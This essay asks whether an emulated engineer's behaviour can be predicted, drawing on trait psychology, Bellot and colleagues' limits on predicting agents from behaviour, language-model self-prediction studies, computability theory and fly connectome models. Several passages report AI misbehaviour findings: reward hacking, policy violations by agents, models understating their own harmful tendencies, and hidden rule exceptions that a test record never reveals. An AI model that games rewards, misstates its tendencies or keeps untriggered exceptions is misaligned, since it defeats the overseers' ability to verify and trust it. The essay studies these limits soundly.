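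In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hartshorne and May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in various settings, including the classroom, the home and athletic contests. Many children who cheated in one setting were honest in another. The average correlation between two of the tests was 0.23. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores on one test predict scores on the other perfectly, and 0 that they don't predict them at all. If honesty follows the usual bell curve, a child who was more honest than most on one test had about a 57 per cent chance of being so on another, only slightly above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

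Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reviewed research on many personality traits. He argued that measures of personality rarely correlate above about 0.30 with what people do in a particular situation, and that psychologists had given traits too much weight relative to circumstances.

Seymour Epstein argued in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that a single act is a poor measure of a person, just as a single exam question is a poor measure of a student. When he averaged people's behaviour and feelings over about two weeks, correlations that had been below 0.3 for single days often rose above 0.8. A standard formula shows why: if any two acts correlate at r, the averages of two sets of n acts correlate at nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.23 and n = 20, the averages correlate at 0.86.

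This supports a judgement of the engineer's general honesty, but it gives much less support to a prediction of what she would do on one occasion. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between a person's average and a single new act cannot exceed the square root of r, here 0.48, even if the average covers thirty years. Mischel and Peake also objected in 1982 that averaging over repeated occasions mainly shows that people are stable within a situation. Students who were punctual for one class stayed punctual for it, but their punctuality was a much weaker guide to whether they kept tidy notes.

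In *Behavior as a Function of the Situation* (1983), Funder and Ozer converted the results of famous experiments on situational pressure, including Milgram's studies of obedience, into correlations and got values between 0.36 and 0.42. The effects of personality were therefore not much smaller than the situational effects that had impressed psychologists. This is a good defence of traits, but it should not reassure the director, because the program's situation will differ from the engineer's in many ways at once.

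### Two models that fit the same record

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer could infer from a far better record than the engineer's. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a world model, a set of cause-and-effect rules that gives the probable results of each decision. They also assume that it always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, meaning the highest average score according to its model. The agent is grounded in an environment if its world model assigns the true probability to every outcome of every decision there. The observer knows the agent's circumstances, decisions and scores well enough to work out all these probabilities exactly, but he cannot see the world model.

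Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. A patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or 1, and the outcome is good (1) or bad (0). Patients come in five equally common types, which differ in ways the observer cannot see, such as their attitudes to health. The AI is grounded among its usual patients. Its owners now want to use it for people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table compares two world models the AI might have. Each pair of numbers gives the outcomes under treatments 0 and 1, in that order.

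| Type of patient | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcomes, both models | Pressure fixed at 1, model A | Pressure fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The two models agree about every usual patient, so the observer could watch the AI treat them forever without learning which model it has. The models differ only about patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure the drug changes. With model A, the AI expects an average outcome of 0.8 from treatment 1 and 0.2 from treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 1. With model B, it expects 0.4 from treatment 1 and 0.8 from treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 0.

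Most observers would probably have predicted treatment 1 with some confidence, because among usual patients whose blood pressure was already 1, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time.

The record does limit how much better or worse than treatment 0 the AI can rate treatment 1. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who are 40 per cent of patients. Treatment 1 works for both types and treatment 0 only for type 4, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 0.2 on the overall average. For the other 60 per cent, the AI's model could have anything from only treatment 1 working to only treatment 0 working, which can raise or lower the lead by up to 0.6. The lead therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8, so the AI could choose either treatment.

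Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a changed environment if an observer can rule out at least one decision because no world model that fits the record would make it the best. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Their Theorem 1 covers changes that fix a variable, such as blood pressure, at a known value. Under such a change, the observer can rule out a decision exactly when some alternative would beat it even on the assumptions least favourable to that alternative about all the cases in which the variable would otherwise have had a different value.

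In the medical example, he can rule out treatment 0 if

P₁(good outcome and pressure 1) − P₀(good outcome and pressure 1) > 1 − P(pressure 1),

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities under the two treatments. The left side is 0.2 and the right side 0.6, so he can't. But suppose that 80 per cent of the usual patients had blood pressure 1 and that the treatments worked equally well for them as before. The left side would be 0.4 and the right side 0.2, and the observer could be certain that the AI would choose treatment 1 for patients on the drug. With these success rates, he can be certain whenever more than two-thirds of the usual patients already have blood pressure 1.

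This suggests that to predict how the program will behave without an inspector, the director should look in the engineer's record for occasions when she had no inspector. The more of them there were, the fewer surprises are possible. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing an agent in several environments helps, for the same reason. They prove too that if the agent knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and nobody knows how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains.

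The theorem assumes a perfectly competent and consistent agent, which the engineer was not. Relaxing the assumptions generally makes prediction harder. If the medical AI's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1, the lead of treatment 1 could be as low as −0.55. If the AI pursues its own idea of health, which matches the measured outcome in at least 90 per cent of good cases, the calculation guarantees only that the lead is at least −0.64. If its goal might have nothing to do with the measured outcome, the record doesn't help predict what it will do.

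Some questions about an agent's motives remain open even under the original assumptions. For example, an investigator might ask whether the agent expects the same result for a client as it would if that client had belonged to another ethnic group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any record of the agent's past behaviour is compatible both with the answer "exactly the same" and with answers far from it.

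But these limits apply only when behaviour is the sole evidence. Knowing something about how the variables affect one another, for instance from medical research, can narrow the range. The director also knows that the engineer was human, which rules out many world models that would fit her record.

### A thousand correct predictions

A real observer has only a finite record, unlike the observer in the theorem, who knows every probability exactly. Suppose an old colleague predicted the engineer's decisions in 1,000 cases, drawn independently from her ordinary work, and was right every time. If his error rate in such cases is p, the chance of a perfect run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. With 95 per cent confidence, then, his error rate in such cases is at most about 0.3 per cent.

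His true error rate could be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate as high as about 3,000 wrong predictions in a million similar cases, and some of these could involve the sort of act the director fears. To bring that upper limit down to one in 100,000, the colleague would need about 300,000 correct predictions in a row, which is 15 times the number of serious decisions in her career.

The 0.3 per cent limit is too low if the cases are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 decisions came from 50 projects, and the engineer nearly always decided the same way within a project. The colleague has then passed closer to 50 tests than 1,000, and the limit on his error rate rises to almost 6 per cent.

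The new cases must also resemble the old ones. If one in 20 of the program's decisions is of a kind the engineer never faced, the test doesn't limit the errors in those cases. In a million decisions, the colleague could be wrong about all 50,000 of the new kind and 2,850 of the familiar kind.

A new kind of case can be hard to recognise. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight language model, a script containing a function with two parameters called "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, the model misstated the range of numbers that the function returns. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which does not change how the code works, the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. A tester who had tried only neutral names would have had little reason to think that "max" and "min" made a new kind of case.

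### A machine that looks up its answers

A perfect score on a finite test also does not establish how the system produced its answers. The philosopher Ned Block showed this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with an imaginary machine that converses by keyboard. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into, say, an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass any hour-long conversational test, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own.

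The director may care less about whether the machine is intelligent than about what it does after its list ends. If the programmers had filled the list with an hour of the engineer's answers, the machine would be a perfect substitute for her for that hour. After that, it might print nothing, or some unrelated text the programmers had added, and the hour of perfect agreement would be no evidence about which.

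No real system could work like Block's machine, which looks up each reply in a stored list of conversations. If a person can make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, the list needs 1,000³⁰ (10⁹⁰) entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A brain or computer that answers well over such a range must use rules that each cover many cases, and a rule that has worked in many different cases will often work in the next one. Block's machine is a poor reason to ignore a long and varied record of behaviour.

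However, the limit on size does not determine which rules a system uses. Models A and B of the medical AI are equally small, and an exception to a rule can take up hardly any memory. "Report every mistake" and "report every mistake unless it would bankrupt the firm" differ by a few words and produce the same record at a firm that was never near bankruptcy. So although the engineer's brain can't have held a separate answer for every situation, it could easily have held an exception that no situation in her life had triggered.

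### What others of the same kind reveal

Investigators can often choose between rules by looking at similar systems. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained neural networks to observe simple agents on a grid and predict their next move. Each agent had fixed probabilities of moving up, down, left or right, or staying still. In one population, most agents almost always repeated a single move, while in another they varied their moves.

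After seeing an agent go left once, an observer's best estimate of the chance that it will go left again is about 96 per cent if the agent comes from the first population and 25 per cent if it comes from the mixed population. The trained networks came close to such ideal estimates. They did worse with agents from a population they had not trained on, because they were applying what they had learned about a different kind of agent.

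With an emulation, the director can likewise use experience of other people to predict a lot from a few facts about the engineer. That experience only helps if the copy is the same kind of agent as those people, and researchers dispute whether a program trained to imitate people shares their motives.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how far such knowledge goes with current language models. They used nine sets of tests of behaviour, including one on how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Within each set they varied the conditions, such as the school subject of the question, and tried to predict in which conditions a model would misbehave most. The average behaviour of other models correlated at 0.53 with that of the model in question. When they instead ran the model on newly written scenarios that matched the same descriptions, its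 behaviour there correlated at only 0.14 with its behaviour in the original tests. (These figures compare conditions within one model, so they are not comparable with Mischel's, which compare people.)

An average correlation of 0.53 is useful, but the correlation varied widely between tests. It was 0.89 for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, and −0.09 for one set of tests on whether models acting as agents violate policy. Models differed much more from one another on those policy tests, so knowing how the others behaved did not help predict a model's behaviour.

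The director has the same difficulty. The laboratory copied this engineer because she was unusually honest, and general knowledge of people is least useful for the traits that made her unusual.

### Asking the source about itself

The engineer might have known things about herself that no colleague could have learned by watching her. If so, it would have been worth asking her, before she died, how she would behave as a program. Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) tested whether language models have this kind of self-knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama 70B, a model from Meta, on 30,000 questions about its own responses, such as what the second character of its reply to a given prompt would be. They also trained OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour.

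On sets of prompts that neither model had seen in training, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8 per cent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent and Llama 36.6. Extra training examples hardly helped GPT-4o predict Llama, and its accuracy levelled off at 35.2 per cent. Llama seems to have used something about itself that GPT-4o could not learn from a long record of Llama's behaviour.

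Binder and colleagues found no such advantage on the task closest to the director's concerns, which was predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user said "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this correctly 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent. Self-prediction also failed for long outputs. When models had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

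Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it may predict itself better without any special access. They compared 21 models' answers to questions about grammar and word choice with the probabilities each model gave to the words themselves. After accounting for the similarity between models, including some that differed only by random seed, they found no evidence that models had an advantage in predicting themselves. This is not quite a failed replication of the earlier experiment, because they did no fine-tuning, and the models in that experiment also predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning.

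Some later results are more favourable. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), models with no special training estimated the probabilities of their own outputs better, on average, than other models did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help predict that behaviour more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. But models from other families can differ a great deal, so the objection about similarity may apply here too. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), Zeng, Assis and Wang used further training to improve models' answers about their own behaviour, but concluded that the improvement may not come from privileged access.

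Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's kind of training on four newer models, and all four improved. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting its single replies rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation between its descriptions of its general tendencies and its actual behaviour hardly changed, going from 0.18 to 0.19. On tests of harmful behaviour, the rates models gave for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for capable AI agents in general. An engineer who swore before her death that she would never falsify a calculation might likewise have been describing how a good engineer behaves rather than how she would behave.

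Examining the source's internal workings instead of asking it might avoid such bias. Karvonen and colleagues tried this with two language models. They had another AI model predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the studied model's behaviour, first from the transcript alone and then with one of three tools that interpret the studied model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped to uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

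Binder and colleagues suggest a simple explanation for the successes in self-prediction. A model asked for the second character of its reply may first work out the reply internally and then pick out the character. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that the result fits this explanation, and they point out that this process does not require the model to monitor its own internal states. The explanation would also account for why self-prediction works for one word but fails for a whole story, which is too long to work out in advance. If it is right, Llama predicted its replies by starting to produce them, without drawing on stored knowledge of its own tendencies.

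## Whether a copy can be predicted without being run

If Llama did predict its replies by starting to produce them, the director cannot use the same method, because it requires running the system at least partly. Some computer scientists and philosophers think that running a complex system is often the only way to predict what it will do, even when every step is fixed in advance.

A system is determined if its present state and the laws it follows fix what it will do, and predictable if somebody can find out in time what that will be. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) points out that determinism alone is easy to claim, since a believer can always say that everything is written in an encyclopedia that only God can read. He counts a system as predictable only if some physically possible technology would let an outsider learn enough about it, without destroying it,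 to give accurate probabilities for what it will do. By this standard a radioactive atom is predictable, although nothing determines when it will decay, because physicists can calculate the odds exactly. By contrast, the engineer's emulation is a program, so its state, inputs and random numbers determine everything it does, but the director still has no forecast of its behaviour.

### No single method for all programs

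Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. If a checker could do this, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to test whether that program stops when given its own text. The contrary program runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the checker answers, so the checker is wrong about at least one program.

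Rice's theorem extends this result from stopping to any behaviour that some programs show and others don't. Suppose the director had a checker that could determine whether any given program would ever falsify a load calculation. To learn whether a program P stops, he could write a new program that runs P in isolation and falsifies a calculation as soon as P stops, then apply the checker to the new program. This would give him a general test for stopping, which is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

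In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) cites Rice's theorem to support the broader claim that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of an AI smarter than any human, even if they know its goals. His own proof supposes that a person could predict all the AI's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions and would be as smart as the AI, which contradicts the assumption that the AI is smarter than any human.

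In his proof, Yampolskiy concludes too quickly that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. A clerk with a chess program's source code and enough paper could work out every move it will make, and still lose to it if he had to choose his own moves without the code. Yampolskiy's claim is more convincing for an unaided person facing a new problem. He also accepts that statistical predictions can beat chance, and notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't foresee its moves but knew it would try to win.

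Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but we can still know a great deal about a particular one. Anyone who reads a program that only prints "I refuse to sign" can see that it will never falsify a calculation. Aaronson observes that it is easy to decide whether most programs that arise in practice will stop. Programmers can also write a program so that others can check it. If every report must pass through a short routine that recalculates the loads, an inspector might be able to prove, by studying that routine alone, that no false figure will be reported. The microwave oven's controller was easy to check for a similar reason. An emulation of the engineer, however, would copy all the complexity of a brain that nobody designed for inspection.

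Running a program doesn't get around the theorem either. Yampolskiy quotes Rahwan and Cebrian, who write that there are limits to verifying that code will always behave well "unless we execute the code". But a program that has falsified nothing for a year may falsify a calculation tomorrow, so running it cannot establish that it will always behave well. If the director asks only about the first year, the theorem no longer applies, because a computer could in principle work through that year for every possible series of inputs. The obstacle would then be the amount of work, and that work would consist of running the program.

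### Predictions that are themselves runs

An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a century without calculating where it will be on each day before that. Stephen Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many processes, which he called computationally irreducible, allow no such shortcut. One of his examples is a row of black and white cells that produces a new row at each step. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell turns black when it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell turns black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. Starting from one black cell, the middle column soon looks random, and nobody knows a formula that gives the colour of its millionth cell without working through the rows above. Nobody has proved that such a formula is impossible, and it is also unknown whether a brain is irreducible.

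If there is no shortcut to computing an emulation's behaviour, a full forecast of its day would take about as much computing as running it for that day. The forecast would still be possible. Aaronson notes that a predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the system it predicts. For example, a single program can simulate any program that takes n² steps in about n^2.0001 steps. But such a predictor works by simulating the system, and he sees no way to distinguish in practice between a perfect predictor of a person and a second copy of that person.

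He thinks that reliably predicting even one decision might require such a copy. People can base a choice on anything, such as whether a half-forgotten childhood friend's name has an even number of letters, so a predictor that never fails would need everything the person knows. A laboratory would therefore probably have to run the program to give the director a complete forecast of it.

Useful predictions usually leave out most of the detail. Yampolskiy reports work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when described more coarsely, with simpler rules that reproduce the large-scale pattern. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that full verification of general-purpose AI systems is no longer feasible, and that researchers should predict safety or performance in given conditions instead of complete behaviour. It gives the example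 of six self-driving systems that all score 62.5 per cent on average. One does worse as roads get more winding and another as fog gets thicker, so a passenger who knows the route and the weather can predict well how either will perform. Two others fail in patterns too complicated for a simple rule, and the average is of little help in predicting them.

The patterns used to predict a system's behaviour must first be found in earlier runs. For a copy that has never run, those runs must come from its source or from similar systems.

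### What the source has already worked out

A copy can be easier to predict than a newly designed system because its source has already run in some situations. If an exact copy starts in the same state as the source did, and meets the same inputs and the same random events, it must do the same thing. An investigator can then look up what the source did, even if there was no way to work it out without running the system. For example, a language model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw. If its developers have saved a conversation and the random numbers used in it, they know what a copy would write in the same conversation given the same numbers, except that small differences in how computers do the arithmetic can make even one model's runs diverge.

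The engineer's record is a much less useful precedent for her copy than old conversations are for a language model. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so each new conversation starts from the same state as the old ones. The engineer's brain changed with everything that happened to her, so nothing she did started from the state the laboratory scanned.

The scan would also contain errors, and errors can grow. Suppose that the emulation's state differs from hers by one part in a billion, and that the difference grows e-fold (about 2.7 times) each second. After t seconds an initial error ε has become εeᵗ, so it reaches full size when t = ln(1/ε). For one part in a billion,

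t = ln(10⁹) ≈ 20.7 seconds.

A scan a thousand times more accurate would extend the prediction by only 6.9 seconds. To predict her behaviour for one minute, the laboratory would need a scan accurate to about one part in 10²⁶.

The growth rate here is only an illustration. Aaronson treats it as an open question whether a microscopic change takes seconds, hours or days to show up in brain activity. If the error grew by a factor of e each day, the same scan would give useful predictions for about three weeks. The error is also unlikely to grow steadily. In the simplest picture, a neuron fires only if its incoming signals exceed a threshold, so most tiny changes would not affect which neurons fire, but a few would affect it greatly.

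### Weather, climate and character

A copy's character may be predictable even when its individual acts are not. Aaronson imagines a supercomputer that is given the positions and speeds of the atmosphere's molecules as precisely as quantum mechanics allows, and calculates a 23 per cent chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain date next year. One extra butterfly might decide whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23 per cent, because the forecast already averages over a huge number of possible histories. Similarly, the emulation might word every letter differently from the engineer and still refuse bribes as often as she did.

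Aaronson doubts that small differences always wash out in brains. A butterfly won't change how often it storms in Shanghai, but one neuron's firing could lead a person to make a very bad decision that affects the rest of her life. If he is right, small differences can alter a disposition when they tip a nearly balanced choice and the result has a lasting effect. Suppose two copies of the engineer each find a mistake of their own late on a Friday. One reports it and is thanked, which makes reporting easier the next time. The other waits until Monday, when nobody seems to care, and the next time it waits a week. A year later, the second copy may be a good deal less honest than the first, although they came from the same file. Daily restarts would prevent this, but they would also keep the copies from learning anything.

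Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, expects a replica to diverge from its original because digital computers represent quantities in steps, whereas brains also use continuous ones, such as the interval between two nerve impulses. Sandberg and Bostrom had argued that noise blurs continuous quantities anyway, so sufficiently small digital steps lose nothing important. Shores replies that the noise is useful. He cites research in which analogue noise helped artificial neural networks learn, because errors led them to try new connections.

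Shores adds that the brain's noise may be hard to imitate. Researchers have found 1/f noise in the brain, which the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot classed as "wild". In wild noise, extreme events are far more common than in a bell curve, and the effects of each event can recur at unpredictable intervals long afterwards. Shores concludes that a perfect emulation might "veer off wildly" from the person it copied and become somebody else.

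Much of Shores's argument is plausible for single acts, and ordinary noise would be enough to make those diverge. The threat to dispositions is weaker than Shores suggests. The term 1/f describes how the strength of a fluctuation depends on its frequency, and such noise need not contain unlimited extremes. Neurons also can't fire infinitely fast, and a digital computer can generate a close imitation of 1/f noise.

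Shores asks whether a faithful copy of a slot machine should give the same results as the original or its own unpredictable ones. A casino owner would be content with either if the odds were the same, because the odds determine what he earns. Likewise, the director needs only the odds to match if he wants to know whether the program is generally honest. If he wants to know what it will do on a particular day, he needs to predict individual results, as a gambler would.

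### Whether physics forbids a good enough copy

Aaronson asks whether even the odds might be out of reach. Quantum mechanics describes the smallest useful system, a qubit, as a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ of two basic states. Measuring it gives only a 0 or a 1 and destroys the rest of the information about α and β. The no-cloning theorem states that no procedure can turn one unknown qubit into two of the same. The pair would have to be

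α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩,

which contains squares and products of α and β, while quantum processes can only act on these numbers linearly.

A scanner therefore can't record every physical detail of a brain. This matters to the director only if the missing details affect decisions. Aaronson doesn't believe the brain is a quantum computer, but he describes a chain of events through which such details might affect a decision: a photon alters the paths of a few molecules, a channel in a neuron's membrane opens, the neuron fires, and other neurons fire in turn.

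Ordinary quantum randomness would still let a predictor calculate the odds of each choice. Aaronson therefore adds a more speculative idea, the "freebit", a qubit whose state traces back to the beginning of the universe without ever having left a measurable record. People would have no agreed basis for assigning that state a probability. If freebits influence brains, no scan could give reliable odds for some human choices.

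Aaronson is sceptical of this picture and says that future findings could refute it. He allows that the smallest details relevant to thought may be many orders of magnitude larger than those the no-cloning theorem protects. A scanner could then record every detail that matters to thought. No experiment has settled this, but the theorem alone is no reason to think that a brain can't be copied well enough to predict its general behaviour.

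Brain scans have so far predicted choices only modestly well. Aaronson cites an experiment by Soon and colleagues that used scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, at least four seconds ahead, and was right about 60 per cent of the time. His own crude program, which only looked for patterns in a user's earlier key presses, regularly reached about 70 per cent. The tasks were different, so these figures don't show that past behaviour is a better predictor than scans. Aaronson also warns that success with small choices may not extend to large ones. A machine could correctly predict most people's dinners and socks but fail to predict the decisions that change their lives, which are closer to the ones the director fears.

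### Copies that defy the forecast

Even a good forecast can fail if the copy hears of it. If the director tells the emulation that it will refuse the client on Monday, it might accept the client to prove him wrong. Even a simple deterministic device can defeat every forecast announced to it. For example, a lamp can be wired to switch on when someone enters the prediction "off" and to stay off when someone enters "on". Aaronson suggests putting the prediction in a sealed envelope and opening it after the copy has acted.

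Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a person can sometimes defeat a prediction about her even if it is kept secret. If she has the same information and computing power as the predictor, she can work out the prediction for herself and do something else. This would hold even in a fully determined world and against a predictor who knew all the facts and laws.

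Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a gap in Scriven's argument, which assumes that both sides can have enough time to finish their calculations. Suppose the engineer's emulation can calculate for an hour. To predict it, the director's computer must work through that hour and so needs slightly more than an hour's worth of calculation. The emulation would need at least as much to reproduce the computer's work, but it has only an hour. If it is given more, the computer needs more too. For any given agent there can be a predictor strong enough to succeed, and for any given predictor there can be an agent strong enough to escape, but there may be no contest in which both have enough time.

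Writers on free will also disagree about what the paradox of predictability shows. Takács argues that it makes an all-knowing predictor impossible and determinism self-contradictory. Syrakos (2023), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, rejects attempts to use it to show that determinism leaves room for free will. The lamp is a problem for Takács's claim about determinism, since it is fully determined and still makes any forecast it receives false.

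Lewis and Richardson's reply applies to predictors who calculate more than the agent does, but the director relies on the engineer's record instead of calculating. The emulation remembers her life better than he does, and it could guess without any simulation that he expects it to refuse. To rely on the record, he must therefore also believe that the emulation doesn't want to surprise him.

### Playing against one's own copy

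A copy can also try to predict another copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the players are two copies of the emulated engineer on separate machines, and the prize is extra hours of computing time. The table shows the hours one copy receives.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **This copy cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
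| **This copy defects** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting brings a copy more hours whatever the other copy does. But exact copies in the same state, with the same inputs and random events, always make the same choice, so they either both cooperate and get three hours each or both defect and get one hour each. A copy that finds itself cooperating can therefore be sure that the other is cooperating too.

It is disputed whether this makes it rational to cooperate, because neither copy's choice causes the other's. Aaronson discusses the same difficulty in Newcomb's paradox. A predictor with a perfect record has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that he would also take a second box holding $1,000. Aaronson would take only the closed box. He reasons that such a reliable predictor must be running a copy of him, and that for all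 he knows he is that copy, in which case his decision affects what goes into the box. Predicting the copies doesn't require settling this dispute, since each copy's choice reveals the other's either way, but the director would still have to run one of them to learn what it chose.

One copy's choice is weaker evidence of the other's when the two receive different inputs. If they choose alike with probability p, a copy can expect 3p hours after cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p after defecting. Cooperating therefore predicts more hours only if p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Suppose both choices were equally likely beforehand, and each copy then reads a different message that has a 20 per cent chance of reversing its choice, independently of the other. They choose alike with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent, which is below that threshold. If each message had a 50 per cent chance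 of reversing the choice, one copy's choice would be no evidence of the other's.

Suppose that in the last week of her life the engineer herself had played against the emulation that the laboratory would later build, sealing her choice in an envelope. Her choice would have been some evidence of what the emulation would choose. But unlike her, the emulation would choose knowing that she was dead and could no longer gain anything from its cooperation.

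## From a brain's wiring to its behaviour

Every forecast of the emulation so far assumes that the laboratory has copied whatever made the engineer behave as she did. Her scan mainly records which neurons she had and how they were connected. Neuroscientists have tested how far such a record determines behaviour by building models from animals' wiring and comparing the models with living animals. They use the model to learn about the animal, whereas the director wants to use knowledge of a person to predict a model. Both kinds of prediction fail if the model doesn't match the brain, so the animal experiments are still useful evidence about whether copying preserves what produces behaviour.

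### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain and all the synapses between them. Suppose a connectome shows ten synapses from neuron A to neuron B. To simulate B, a modeller also needs to know whether A excites or inhibits it, how strongly each synapse acts, how much input B needs before it fires, and how fast the effect of an input fades. Electron microscope images show the shapes of cells and synapses but give at best indirect evidence of these properties. Modellers therefore take them from experiments on other cells, assume that similar cells share them, or adjust them until the model behaves as it should.

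Some signals don't pass through synapses, as Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) point out in *Connectomes*, a review of the field. Neurons can exchange current through direct electrical contacts called gap junctions. They also respond to neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that can change how a whole circuit works. Glia, the other main cells of the brain, help regulate synapses. Synapses also change with experience, but a connectome shows one brain at one moment.

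The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues in *Everything and More* that neuromodulators and hormones are enough to show that a connectome can't reproduce a mind. A drug can quickly make someone calm, excited or sleepy, probably without changing any connections. Two brains with the same wiring can therefore be in different psychological states, and the wiring diagram doesn't show which state either is in. An emulation with all the engineer's connections but the wrong level of serotonin might be more impulsive than she was.

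This is a good argument against relying on wiring alone, but a laboratory could add the chemicals to its model. Mandelbaum replies that every finer level of detail requires more data, and that emulation would be unfeasible for a long time if it required copying every molecule. The director, however, already has a finished program and needs to know whether its builders included enough detail.

The builders' choices about how to run the model matter too. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, explain that a computer advances a simulated brain in small jumps of time. If the jumps are too long, neurons start to fire in step with one another when real ones would not. Shorter jumps are usually more accurate, but halving their length typically doubles the computing. Also, if synapses store memories, as many neuroscientists think,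 tracing software that misses some synapses might erase or distort some of the person's memories.

### Worms and flies

If wiring alone determined behaviour, *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons, would be the easiest animal to emulate. Researchers published its connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons, in 1986. The map is still a poor guide to how activity spreads between neurons in a living worm, according to studies cited in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024). Part of the reason is that worm neurons also send each other chemical signals outside their synapses, which a simulation built only from the map leaves out.

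Shiu and colleagues had more success with the fruit fly. They modelled more than 125,000 neurons with one simple rule. Each neuron has a voltage v, which rests at −52 millivolts. When another neuron fires, it changes a quantity g by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two, upwards if it excites and downwards if it inhibits. Between these events,

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20,  dg/dt = −g / 5,

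with time in milliseconds. The input g pushes the voltage away from rest, and both effects then fade. If v reaches −45, the neuron fires and returns to −52. With these values, a resting neuron fires only if signals arrive at about 160 excitatory synapses at once, or at more of them over a longer time. The 0.275 was the only number the team left free. The others came from earlier work on flies.

The researchers then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. MN9 fired in every simulation that used the real wiring. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the details of the wiring.

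They also predicted which of 106 neuron types would lift the proboscis if activated, and checked the predictions by activating each type with light in living flies.

| | Proboscis lifted | Not lifted |
|---|---|---|
| **Model predicted a lift** | 10 | 1 |
| **Model predicted no lift** | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types (95 per cent), but always predicting "no lift" would have been right about 92 (87 per cent). The model missed four of the 14 types that did lift the proboscis. A high overall score can therefore hide many misses among rare cases, which are the ones the director fears. Of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments. Of the 58 that remain without these 106, 84 per cent agreed.

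Experiments confirmed some surprising predictions of the model, which had not been fitted to the results. It predicted that taste neurons labelled Ir94e inhibit feeding, although earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to low salt. It also made the finer prediction that bitter-sensing neurons would stop a fly from responding to strong sugar but Ir94e neurons would not.

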